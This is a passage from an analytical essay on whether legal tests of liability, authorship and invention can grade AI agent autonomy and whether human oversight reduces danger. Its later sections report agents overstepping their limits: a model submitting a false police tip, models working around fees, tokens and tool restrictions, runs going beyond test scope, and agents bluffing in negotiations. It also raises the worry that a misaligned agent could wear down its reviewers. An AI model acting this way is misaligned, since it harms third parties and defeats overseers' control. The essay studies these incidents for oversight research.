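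The argument about the update is directly about autonomy, because it identifies when a person stopped being involved. AB 316 lets the landlord use it to blame the supplier. He probably cannot use it to blame the agent, because the statute protects evidence about the fault of any other "person or entity", and a program is legally neither.

The last argument is harder because it presents the barred defence as a claim about foreseeability. If courts accepted it, AB 316 would achieve very little, and owners of the most independent agents would have the best excuse. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that a developer should not escape liability merely because the harm happened in a novel or obscure way. On that approach, the landlord's argument fails if a careful person would have realised that an agent told to save fuel might leave tenants cold.

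AB 316 also restricts only the defendant. It doesn't stop the tenant from trying to prove the landlord was careless by showing that the agent ran all winter unsupervised. Evidence of high autonomy can therefore count against the landlord, even though he can't use the agent's autonomy as a defense.

The tenant still has to prove her case. The law firm Baker Botts explains in *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* that the statute does not make companies liable regardless of care. The firm suggests that companies may need records of testing, monitoring logs, evidence of human oversight in high-stakes decisions and a history of model updates. An evaluator grading autonomy would want much of the same material.

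### Products that keep learning

Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but does not have to prove carelessness. The directive counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

The directive requires judges deciding whether a product is defective to consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after it goes on sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. The previous directive, from 1985, let manufacturers escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. That defence would have helped makers of systems that change frequently, but the new directive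 removes it for defects that come from software or updates within the manufacturer's control.

This makes learning relevant to liability, but learning is different from autonomy. A heating system might keep learning by revising its schedule every night, yet need the landlord to approve each revision. Another agent might run a warehouse alone for a month on a model that never changes. The directive also does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not have helped someone in Moffatt's position.

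### Responsibility without a guilty mind

Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, so they are hard to apply when nobody intended what the software did. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose judging the people behind an AI system by objective standards, which do not depend on anyone's state of mind.

Ayres and Balkin use defamation as an example. An American politician who sues over a false statement must prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for the politician, it makes no sense to ask what the chatbot knew. Ayres and Balkin would instead treat the chatbot like a defective product and ask whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing the training data, filtering the output and testing for errors. They argue that courts consider what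 a speaker knew mainly to protect human freedom, since people who fear lawsuits may keep quiet even when they are right, and that software has no such freedom to protect.

They also argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. A pension adviser that replaced its staff with AI agents would still owe its clients the highest standard of care. That standard would be the same whether the adviser used no AI, a supervised agent or an agent that trades unsupervised.

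*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) reaches a similar result by arguing that legal intent is a tool courts use for particular purposes and has never been a description of anyone's mental state. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing their employees' knowledge to them. A court could therefore treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for some purpose and hold its deployer responsible, much as Huberman proposes.

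Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of people who deny that AI can have intentions and therefore always look for a human to blame. The two pairs differ little in practice, because Ayres and Balkin would also let courts presume, where necessary, that an AI program intends the foreseeable consequences of what it does, and both would have people and companies pay.

Gervais and Nay argue that greater autonomy usually shifts risk towards the principal, who chose to delegate. Human agents also surprise their principals, who are still bound by what the agents do within their authority.

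Two experiments support their case. In one, an agent had to build a working web server while the test setup introduced missing software, blocked permissions and corrupted settings. In 50 trials it sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In the other, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They always reached agreement and regularly invented budget limits and costs that were not in their instructions.

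These results bear on the landlord's last argument. Once researchers have published evidence that agents persist through obstacles and bluff in negotiations, a deployer can less easily claim that such behaviour was unforeseeable. The results are weaker evidence about autonomy. An agent that asks permission before every step can also stick to its goal, so persistence does not show that nobody was involved. Moreover, Claude Code built and ran the experiments and made the first evaluation of the results, with little human steering.

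Gervais and Nay do include autonomy and initiative as the first of five factors for deciding whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. The wider the gap between what a person asked for and what the system did, the stronger the case for treating its conduct as legally significant. The other factors are persistence, whether the system was designed to make people rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where it is deployed.

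A court applying this test would have to judge how independent the system was, but it would weigh that judgment against four other considerations, so its decision would not give an autonomy level. Gervais and Nay also accept that the same system could meet the threshold for intent in a claim for damages but not in a criminal case. An evaluator who inferred autonomy from those two results would reach different answers for the same run.

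### What an evaluator could take from a lawsuit

The fourth view is right that liability verdicts cannot show how autonomous an agent is. The shop owner was bound by her agent's orders in both months, so someone who knew only that could not tell which orders she had approved.

But this view fits liability better than ownership. American copyright law requires a human author, so a work with no human contribution gets no copyright. The control test can also change who pays, depending on who had the right to direct the work but not on how closely anyone supervised it.

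The view also assumes that courts can find someone to hold responsible. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that earlier non-human legal persons, from Roman associations to modern companies, always acted through people whom the law could question and replace. AI agents sometimes have no identifiable person in that role. This is a serious problem for victims, but it isn't evidence that the agent is highly autonomous, since a fraudster who hides his identity may be controlling everything the agent does.

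Where liability depends on reasonable care, a court may need facts that do not appear in its verdict. Two hypothetical clinics use the same agent to answer patients' messages. At the first, a nurse reads every reply before it goes out. At the second, replies go out automatically, and a nurse checks one in 50 at the end of the week. At each clinic, the agent tells a patient to take twice the safe dose of a drug.

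Both clinics might lose their cases. The nurse at the first clinic may have approved the reply without reading it properly, and the second clinic may have been wrong to send advice about doses unchecked. The verdicts would then be identical, but the evidence would show that one clinic reviewed every reply before sending it and the other reviewed none. It might also show how long each review took, which messages the agent could not answer alone and who could switch it off. An evaluator could ignore the verdicts and use these facts to place the second clinic's agent higher on an autonomy scale.

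Only some of the evidence in a legal case would help measure an agent's autonomy. Facts about supervision bear on it, but evidence on foreseeability is more likely to concern how often the agent had made similar mistakes, which is closer to reliability. In a medical case, evidence on causation may be about the patient's other medicines.

Courts do not always hear evidence about how an AI system was tested or monitored. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but it did not hear how the airline tested or monitored its chatbot. Stricter liability could make such evidence even scarcer. If California made landlords pay for any harm caused by their AI heating agents, regardless of how careful the landlords had been, a tenant could win without anyone asking whether an engineer was monitoring the boiler.

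## Can records show who decided what, and would the tests agree?

An evaluator comparing the two clinics can count how many replies a nurse read before they went out. To grade autonomy with a contribution test, the evaluator must also work out who decided what, which is harder. Mukherjee and Chang doubt that anyone can do this once a person and an agent have worked closely together.

### Anthropic's count of decisions

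Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) attempts such a count for about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, which about 235,000 people ran between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each transcript and sorted them into planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) and execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). It then attributed each decision to the user or Claude. On average, users made about 70% of a session's planning decisions and 20% of its execution decisions.

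The numbers are consistent with how much Claude did per turn. It took about eight actions per turn when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when it made over 80% of the planning decisions itself. But careful instructions can also lead to long stretches of work. Each prompt led to about 12 actions when the classifier rated the user an expert in the task, and about five when it rated the user a novice.

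Anthropic checked some of its classifiers against data that its software logs automatically. For example, over 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. No such log exists for who made a decision. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agree with a stronger model on the majority of sessions, which is a low bar, and warns that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be treated as correct. The 45 real coding sessions in *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) averaged over 2,200 records each, and 42% of them spanned more than a day.

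The study also leaves out non-interactive use, in which the agent runs without a conversation. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity. It probably includes many of the most autonomous runs, so people's share of planning may be lower across all uses. An average of 70% could mean that every user makes 70% of the planning decisions, or that most users make all of them and the rest make none. The users who make none would be the main concern for a safety framework.

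The study also does not refute Mukherjee and Chang's argument. Its classifier had to attribute each decision to either the human or the AI, so it would have produced a percentage even for a session in which every idea came from both.

### Scoring a text by how predictable it is

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, avoid listing decisions at all. They use the fact that a language model assigns a probability to any text. An unlikely text has high surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. If the text becomes much easier to predict once the model has seen the person's input, then much of the information in it came from the person:

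Human contribution = 1 − (surprisal of the text given the input ÷ surprisal of the text alone)

If a text has 100 units of surprisal without the prompt and 40 with it, the human contribution is 60%.

To test the measure, Xie and colleagues had models polish a complete human draft or write from only a summary, a title or a subject. The scores fell in that order for news articles, paper abstracts and patent abstracts. They followed the same order for poems, which they did not test with only a subject. Three annotators then compared 1,500 pairs of texts and judged which text in each pair contained more human contribution. The majority judgment matched the measure in 95.93% of pairs, and all three annotators agreed in 91.47%.

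Xie and colleagues gave the annotators a definition of human contribution as a ratio of information. They used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which removed the closest cases. The agreement therefore shows that people can apply the definition when the difference is large, but not that the definition is right. The researchers caution that their measure is not a verdict on creativity or authorship. It also covers only text, so it can't score an agent that makes payments.

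Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, found an easy way to inflate a score of human contribution. They asked models to write a news article from a title and to include eight random strings, such as "PX-7A9-A11". An evaluator can predict these strings almost perfectly after seeing the prompt but could not guess them otherwise, so they count as the person's contribution. In one experiment, adding the strings raised the score by 20 points, while replacing the title with a summary of the article raised it by only 17. The same articles from one model averaged 85% human when the evaluator saw the full prompt and 15% when the strings were left out of it.

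Amin and colleagues also make an argument that applies to any method based on the transcript alone, including Anthropic's classifier. A transcript doesn't show who wrote the prompt, and the user may have pasted in a plan from another AI system. Suppose the plan deserves 60 points if the user wrote it and none if she didn't. The evaluator sees the same transcript in both cases, so the safest score is 30, which is wrong by 30 points whoever wrote the plan. This is a worst case, and most users may well write their own prompts. But some of the planning decisions that Anthropic credits to people could have come from another AI system.

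### One session under five tests

Suppose the count is accurate. It is still unclear whether the legal tests would draw the same conclusion from it.

Suppose the manager of a dental practice asks an agent to build a program that reminds patients about appointments. She makes 14 of the session's 20 planning decisions (70%) and 16 of its 80 execution decisions (20%), which matches Anthropic's averages. Her planning decisions include which patients to remind and most of a method for predicting who will forget. Her execution decisions mostly concern the wording of the messages. The agent writes all the code and adds one essential element to the prediction method, giving recent missed appointments more weight than old ones. Suppose also, for comparison, that the method is patentable.

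Her colleague builds a similar program with the split reversed. The agent makes 80% of the planning decisions, including nearly all of those about the prediction method, but he makes 70% of the execution decisions and writes most of the code.

| Test | The manager | The colleague | Who contributed more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK arrangements | Counts as the author | Counts as the author | Neither |
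| US control of expression | Owns the wording of her messages | Owns most of the code | The colleague |
| Conception | Supplied most of the method | Supplied little of the method | The manager |
| Control of means | Could direct every detail | Could direct every detail | Neither |
| User-role levels | Level 2 or 3 | Level 2 | The colleague, or neither |

The American copyright test and the conception test rank the two people in opposite orders because copyright law mostly disregards plans, while patent law mostly disregards the work of carrying them out. The British rule and the control test can't separate the two people, because both people arranged for the program to exist and had the right to tell the agent what to do.

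The user-role levels depend on how much control the software gives the user, which the count leaves out. At Feng and colleagues' level 2, the user can take over the agent's work at any time, while at level 3 the user may only be able to pause the agent and send it comments. The manager's session could fit either level, depending on the software. Since she can't write code, being able to take over may also be less useful to her than to her colleague.

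This is a serious problem for the view that the tests can grade autonomy. Ignoring the threshold and keeping the ranking may work within copyright law, but the ranking changes between copyright and patent law. An evaluator would first have to choose a family of tests, and there is no legal reason to prefer one for measuring autonomy.

A patent court would also treat the same facts differently from a count of decisions. A sole inventor must have conceived everything in a claim, so the manager could lose the patent over the agent's single element, even though she made 14 of the 20 planning decisions.

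### How much each decision should count

One way out is to combine both kinds of decision into a single share. For the manager:

Human share = (0.7 × planning decisions + 0.2 × execution decisions) ÷ all decisions

She made 14 of the 20 planning decisions and 16 of the 80 execution decisions, or 30% of the total. A second classifier reading the same transcript might group related code changes together and divide the plan more finely, so that it lists 50 decisions of each kind. If her share of each kind stayed the same, she would be credited with 35 planning decisions and 10 execution decisions, or 45% of the total.

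| Decisions listed | The manager's share | The colleague's share |
|---|---|---|
| 20 planning, 80 execution | 30% | 60% |
| 50 planning, 50 execution | 45% | 45% |
| 80 planning, 20 execution | 60% | 30% |

The colleague contributed twice as much as the manager, the same amount or half as much, depending on the list. Even when every decision counts equally, the classifier's habits in effect determine the weights.

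Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, set the weights openly. Their score uses an agent's initiative, which is the share of its tasks that it generated itself, and its consultation rate, which is the share for which it sought outside input:

Autonomy = w × initiative + (1 − w) × (1 − consultation rate)

The evaluator chooses w, between 0 and 1. Suppose one agent generates 80% of its tasks and consults someone on half of them, while another generates 30% and consults on 10%. If w is 0.9, the first agent scores 0.77 and the second 0.36. If w is 0.1, they score 0.53 and 0.84, so the order reverses. Trumpler and colleagues suggest that regulated or safety-critical fields might give consultation more weight. That seems sensible within one field, but scores from different fields would no longer be comparable, and a company free to choose w could use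 it to raise or lower its agent's score.

They tried the score on agents managing a simulated beer supply chain. In 240 runs, they instructed the agents to behave at levels modelled on the five user roles, but the scores bunched near the top, averaging 0.83. The "user" was code that approved every request. The trial therefore shows that software can calculate the score from task records, but it provides little evidence of how well the score captures real human involvement.

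Other researchers keep the numbers separate. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) reports how much of an AI draft survives in the experts' final text and how much of the final text is new human work. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) measures contribution to the text, timing, playback type and voice of audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is on screen.

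Separate numbers for planning and execution can still produce a partial ranking. If one agent makes a larger share of both kinds of decisions than another, it is more autonomous however the two shares are weighted. The manager's and the colleague's agents can't be ranked this way, and a safety framework could leave such pairs tied.

### Who shapes the record

All of these methods depend on records, and the people who keep them often have something to gain from what they contain.

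Anyone who claims a copyright or patent has an incentive to overstate the human contribution. In 2024, the Hangzhou Internet Court protected an AI-generated image whose creator had used over 30 prompts and then edited it in Photoshop, according to *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025). A claimant who knows about that ruling can enter 30 prompts even when three would be enough. Companies that want a low autonomy level for their agents have the same incentive, and could add approval steps that nobody takes seriously.

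A defendant may gain by understating the human contribution. If the reminder program sends a patient's diagnosis to the wrong number, the practice would prefer a record showing that the agent chose the recipients by itself. In California the practice could not use the agent's autonomy as a defence, but it could still blame the developer for a fault in the agent. The developer would prefer a record showing that the manager decided nearly everything. If the practice had also tried to patent the prediction method, it would have argued that the manager devised the method, and the patient's lawyer could quote that argument against the practice.

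These incentives affect what people record long before anyone sues. People who expect to claim rights will save their prompts and drafts, while those who expect to be blamed may keep short logs or give the important instructions by phone.

Researchers have built several tools that could help:

- *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a programming tool in which the agent asks for decisions and stores each one as a separate entry that the programmer can edit.
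- *Humanly* (2026) describes a writing program that logs typing, pasting and AI use, then issues a signed certificate. Its developers stress that the certificate "is not an authorship verdict".
- *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) proposes a report on each finished scientific collaboration, with one column for the human's contributions, another for the AI system's, and quotations as evidence.

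None of these removes the incentive. In the third, before the report is written, the human chooses the attribution style and whether the report names the AI system's mistakes plainly or diplomatically. That may suit scientists describing their own work, but an opponent in a patent case would object. A signature doesn't solve the problem either. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that a valid signature does not establish that the recorded history is true or complete. Someone could retype another model's plan by hand, and the typing would look human.

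*Making Software Meaningful* (2026) observes that an agent acting in its user's absence produces most of the record of what it did and why. A tool call in that record shows that the agent sent an email, but not whether the user wanted it or the agent only guessed that she did.

Buyers may do more than software to improve the records. Atamewan (2026) argues in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build* that uncertainty about who contributed what is a separate risk that should affect the price of AI-assisted inventions. If buyers paid less for poorly documented patents, owners would have a reason to keep records that can withstand hostile scrutiny. Those records are awkward to show to outsiders, though. Khan and Kumar K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 16 of their 45 sessions. A company would have to remove these before handing over a log, and could remove inconvenient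 passages at the same time.

### Would trained raters agree?

Even with an honest and complete record, two evaluators might read it differently. Research on related judgements suggests that they often would.

The alpha of 0.93 in *You Shall Not Pass!* was for short written statements, and agreement is lower when raters judge situations. In *DelegationBench* (2026), three annotators read 156 scenarios and decided whether an agent should act, ask, request something or refuse. Their alpha was 0.44, and it rose only to 0.54 when the choice was between acting and not acting. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts rated how much human involvement was feasible in various work tasks, with an alpha of 0.51. The alphas in these last two papers are far below the 0.80 that Caban proposes for deployment decisions.

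The closest evidence comes from *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), which studied people and agents running X-ray experiments together. Two people labelled the intent of 60 messages, and their agreement was 0.47 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance as alpha does. Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories, such as an idea and a decision, which anyone counting decisions has to tell apart. AI models from another company agreed with the study's own AI labels more closely, at about 0.7, so agreement between models is a poor substitute for agreement between people.

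The people who did the work can't always settle who decided what. The 12 researchers interviewed for *Atlas* (2026) used coding agents almost daily, and described difficulty working out how an agent's output served their own research goals. In *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a study of image editing, some participants kept their view of who had contributed what even after they recognised additional activity in the record. The study distinguished gaps in the record from differences in how participants understood contribution. A better log could fill those gaps without resolving the differences in understanding.

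None of these studies asked trained raters to apply the legal tests to agents' logs. Such a study looks feasible. *SWE-chat* (2026) provides a public collection of real coding sessions, about 6,000 of them with more than 355,000 tool calls, according to *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026). It could work as follows:

1. Researchers draw a few hundred sessions, including short and long ones, and train at least three raters per session on written rules for each test.
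2. Each rater lists the decisions independently. This step needs its own agreement score, because a different list can change the human share from 30% to 45%.
3. The raters attribute each decision to the user, the agent, both or "cannot tell".
4. They rank the sessions under each test separately, and the researchers calculate an alpha for each ranking.

The rules would have to cover discarded work. Only 44% of the agent-written code in those sessions remained in the final version, so a rater applying copyright law would ignore many decisions that matter for autonomy.

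An alpha above 0.80 for conception would strongly support using that test, at least for coding. If raters often chose "both" or "cannot tell" in long sessions, Mukherjee and Chang would have the experimental evidence they now lack. A low alpha for every test would favour simpler measures, such as counting approvals.

Agreement alone wouldn't show that the raters were right, so the researchers should add staged sessions. They could tell participants which decisions to make themselves and which to copy from a hidden second model, then check the ratings against the script. They could also test the effect of incentives by telling half the raters that they work for someone claiming a patent and the other half that they work for a company defending a lawsuit. If the two groups ranked the same logs differently, a safety framework could not let companies choose their own raters.

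## Does less human contribution mean more danger?

Even if trained raters agreed perfectly on who decided what, a safety framework could use their scores only if less human contribution meant more danger, and across different kinds of work it often doesn't. Anthropic's scores for nearly a million agent actions contain other mismatches like the one between routine system checks and reactive chemicals. Sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while fetching patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. A company that based safeguards on human contribution alone would put stricter ones on the reminders than on the records or the chemicals.

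Claude made these scores by reading each action along with the surrounding instructions and conversation. It used its general judgement because Anthropic gave it no fixed criteria for each number. Anthropic therefore treats the scores as better for comparing actions than for judging any single one. It averaged them over groups of similar actions and left out the smallest groups, so rare uses are missing. Trading cryptocurrency scored only 2.2 for risk, but Anthropic could not check whether any trades went through. It also believes that many apparent data thefts were tests.

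There is another reason not to read too much into the mismatch. The risk score reflects how bad the consequences would be if something went wrong. Supervision mostly affects something else, which is whether anyone stops the error in time:

Expected harm = chance of an error × chance that nobody stops it × cost of the error

Suppose an agent that sends reminders and an agent that moves chemicals each make an error in one action out of 100. A wrong reminder costs $10 and nobody checks the reminders, so the expected harm is 10 cents per action. A dropped container costs $100,000, but a supervisor catches nine errors out of ten, so the expected harm is $100 per action (0.01 × 0.1 × $100,000). The supervised agent is therefore a thousand times more dangerous, and without the supervisor its expected harm would rise to $1,000. Reducing human involvement can make the same job much more dangerous,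 but the level of human involvement is a poor way to judge which of two different jobs is more dangerous.

### Two agents one click apart

Feng and colleagues describe two money-making agents that differ only by one click of approval. This pair raises a similar problem within a single job. If the two agents are about equally dangerous, a useful score should be about the same for both.

The copyright and patent tests handle this example fairly well. Approving work doesn't make someone its author or inventor, so the click doesn't count and the agents get the same score. Counting approvals would give them different scores.

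How similar the risks are depends on who is clicking to approve the agent's actions. An honest, attentive user might notice that the agent plans to make its money by fraud, and refuse. A user who wants the fraud will approve it at once. Safety frameworks have to cover both kinds of user, because they also address deliberate misuse. In cases of misuse, a large human contribution doesn't mean less danger. A criminal who plans every step of a fraud and has an agent carry it out has contributed far more than someone who types one line and leaves.

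A contribution score also changes when the supervision changes, even if the model doesn't. For this reason, *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses two five-level scales. One rates what an agent can do, and the other rates how much autonomy a company allows it. The company chooses an autonomy level no higher than the agent's capability level, after considering how much harm the agent could do and whether people could undo it. Zheng and colleagues, who work at ExxonMobil, applied the scales to a data engineering agent that the company uses, and gave it a lower autonomy level than its capability would support.

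A contribution score follows only the second scale. If engineers approve every step, a model that could run a whole data system by itself may score about the same as a weak assistant. The stronger model would still have its abilities if someone stole it, or if a manager under pressure turned off the approvals. Capability thresholds are meant to warn a company before that happens, and a score based on current supervision can't replace them.

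Danger also depends on whether people can undo an action. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent, whose changes a programmer can usually reverse, with an agent that sends commands to an industrial chemical process. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample, or about 8,000, were irreversible, and sorting the sample by human contribution would not identify them.

### How often people stop a bad action

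The case for treating human contribution as a sign of safety depends on people stopping errors, and they do stop some. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents tried to do more than their users had authorised. Participants who reviewed the work step by step approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw (40%), while those in an automatic condition approved 142 of 308 (46%).

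A third group wrote rules in advance for what the agent could do. Among the first 94 participants, this group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the step-by-step reviewers. Only 16 of the 94 were in the rule-writing group, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10 to 40 points. But the direction of the gap is a problem for a score based on conception. Writing limits in advance would raise such a score and approving steps would not, yet the people who approved steps were better protected.

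The result was much worse in Anthropic's own test of Claude Code users, where only 13.6% of the paid testers refused a plainly dangerous command. In the formula above, reviewers who stop 60% of errors cut the expected harm to 40% of what it would otherwise be, while reviewers who stop 13.6% cut it only to about 86%. The work could look equally well supervised in the logs in both cases. The two experiments used different actions and participants, so it's hard to say which is closer to everyday work.

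The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described how approval becomes a formality. They grew less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. Even a careful reviewer may not have enough information to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts usually show a command but not its effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

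That paper also comes closest to linking approval with actual incidents. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompts were uninformative, with some overlap. The 80 reports are about 28% of the total, and Claude Code users approved everything automatically in roughly 20% to 40% of sessions, depending on their experience. Automatic approval may therefore be no more common in the reports than in ordinary use, so the reports don't show that it is dangerous. The comparison doesn't show that it is safe either, because the figures cover different software and different periods.

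An evaluator could account for nominal approval by mixing known bad requests with real ones and multiplying the gate share by the proportion of bad requests that reviewers refuse. The purchasing agent with a gate share of 0.4 would score 0.24 if reviewers refused 60% of bad requests, and about 0.05 if they refused 13.6%. This would track danger better than a plain count. However, Feng and colleagues worry that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. Planted requests might not reveal this.

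### When an agent leaves its instructions

A lack of human involvement would presumably matter most for harms that arise because an agent does something nobody wanted. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of case. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that protected some data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

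On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police form. It was working on a test in which it had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, one of which was about the murder. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. They found it in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators.

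This test would have rated as highly autonomous on a share-of-decisions score, since the model chose its own tasks. Anthropic could have used the score to decide which test to watch, but not to find the run that had gone wrong, because every other run would have scored about the same, including those in which the model did something harmless.

A scope test, borrowed from the rule on the scope of employment, looks at the individual action. Whether it catches the false tip depends on how an evaluator defines the scope:

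| What the evaluator asks | Is the false tip out of scope? |
|---|---|
| Was the action a step in the assigned task? | No, because the task was to try things on webpages |
| Did the instructions forbid it? | Probably not |
| Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? | Probably yes |

The second answer is uncertain because of how Anthropic worded its instructions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A lawyer could argue that lying to the police is destructive, but an evaluator with a checklist might well pass it. The third question, which is one of Yao's, works because it concerns consequences.

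Most of the other cases are easier. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to what it calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. A fee or an access token is a clear boundary, so the workaround fails a test based on permission, but it passes one based on purpose because the agent is still trying to do its assigned job. These agents are more like the carter who took a detour on his master's business than one on a frolic of his own.

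An agent's persistence also weakens the link between human decisions and safety. *Let the Agent Do It?* raises the question of what denying a request means when the agent can find another way. If a user refuses one command and the agent gets the same result with a different one, the log contains a real human decision that didn't affect the outcome.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, allows a more direct comparison of the two approaches. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute presumably gave similar instructions each time, so those nine runs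 would get nearly the same share-of-decisions score as the other 34. A scope test would distinguish them if it treated the simulated network as the limit.

In September, Anthropic described earlier incidents in which its models took harmful actions on real systems but "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given". Those actions were within the scope of the task but outside the set of systems the models were supposed to touch. A scope test therefore catches departures better than a share of decisions does, but only if someone writes down in advance what the agent may affect. If the evaluator sets the scope afterwards, they can declare anything that turned out badly out of scope.

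In response to the October cases, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. This reduced what the models could reach without adding human decisions to any run.

### The data that would settle it

Nobody has yet scored a large set of agent runs for human contribution and then checked which ones led to incidents. Anthropic's October report doesn't provide enough data to do this. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that it omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed, and the share of runs affected. More incident reports would help only partly, because an evaluator also needs to know how much people contributed to runs without incidents.

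Even complete records could mislead, because people tend to supervise dangerous work more closely. Closely supervised agents might therefore have serious accidents more often, much as patients in intensive care die more often than patients on other wards. Assigning supervision at random would avoid this problem. A company could take sessions with the same agent, tools and kind of task, require approval for consequential steps in a randomly chosen half, and let the agent run without approval in the other half. It would have to do this in a sandbox, or with work where mistakes would do little harm.

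The study would need to be large. If agents caused an incident in one session out of 1,000 with approval and two out of 1,000 without it, researchers would need about 23,500 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is feasible for a company that has already analysed 400,000 sessions, though probably not for an outside evaluator. Counting near misses, such as a forbidden action that a reviewer stopped, would reduce the number of sessions needed.

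Raters should score each session for human contribution before they learn how it ended, since knowing about an accident could change their view of who was in charge. Researchers should also record how often reviewers refuse legitimate requests, because a reviewer who refuses everything stops every bad action but makes the agent useless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) uses a small design of this kind, in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about both unsafe and legitimate requests. Two of its four interfaces contain identical facts, arranged by time in one and by combined consequences in the other, so comparing them isolates the effect of presentation. Researchers should judge whole runs as well as single steps because, as the paper's title suggests, several harmless-looking actions can add up to a forbidden one.

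Researchers would predict incidents from the agent's capability, its tools and the task, then check whether adding the human-contribution score improved the predictions. If it did, the score would belong in a safety framework. If only the reviewers' measured refusal rate improved them, companies would do better to test their reviewers than to count the decisions those reviewers make. Either result would come from small, fairly common incidents, and might not hold for the rare catastrophes that capability thresholds are meant to prevent, particularly if a more capable agent were also better at getting its reviewers to approve its actions.
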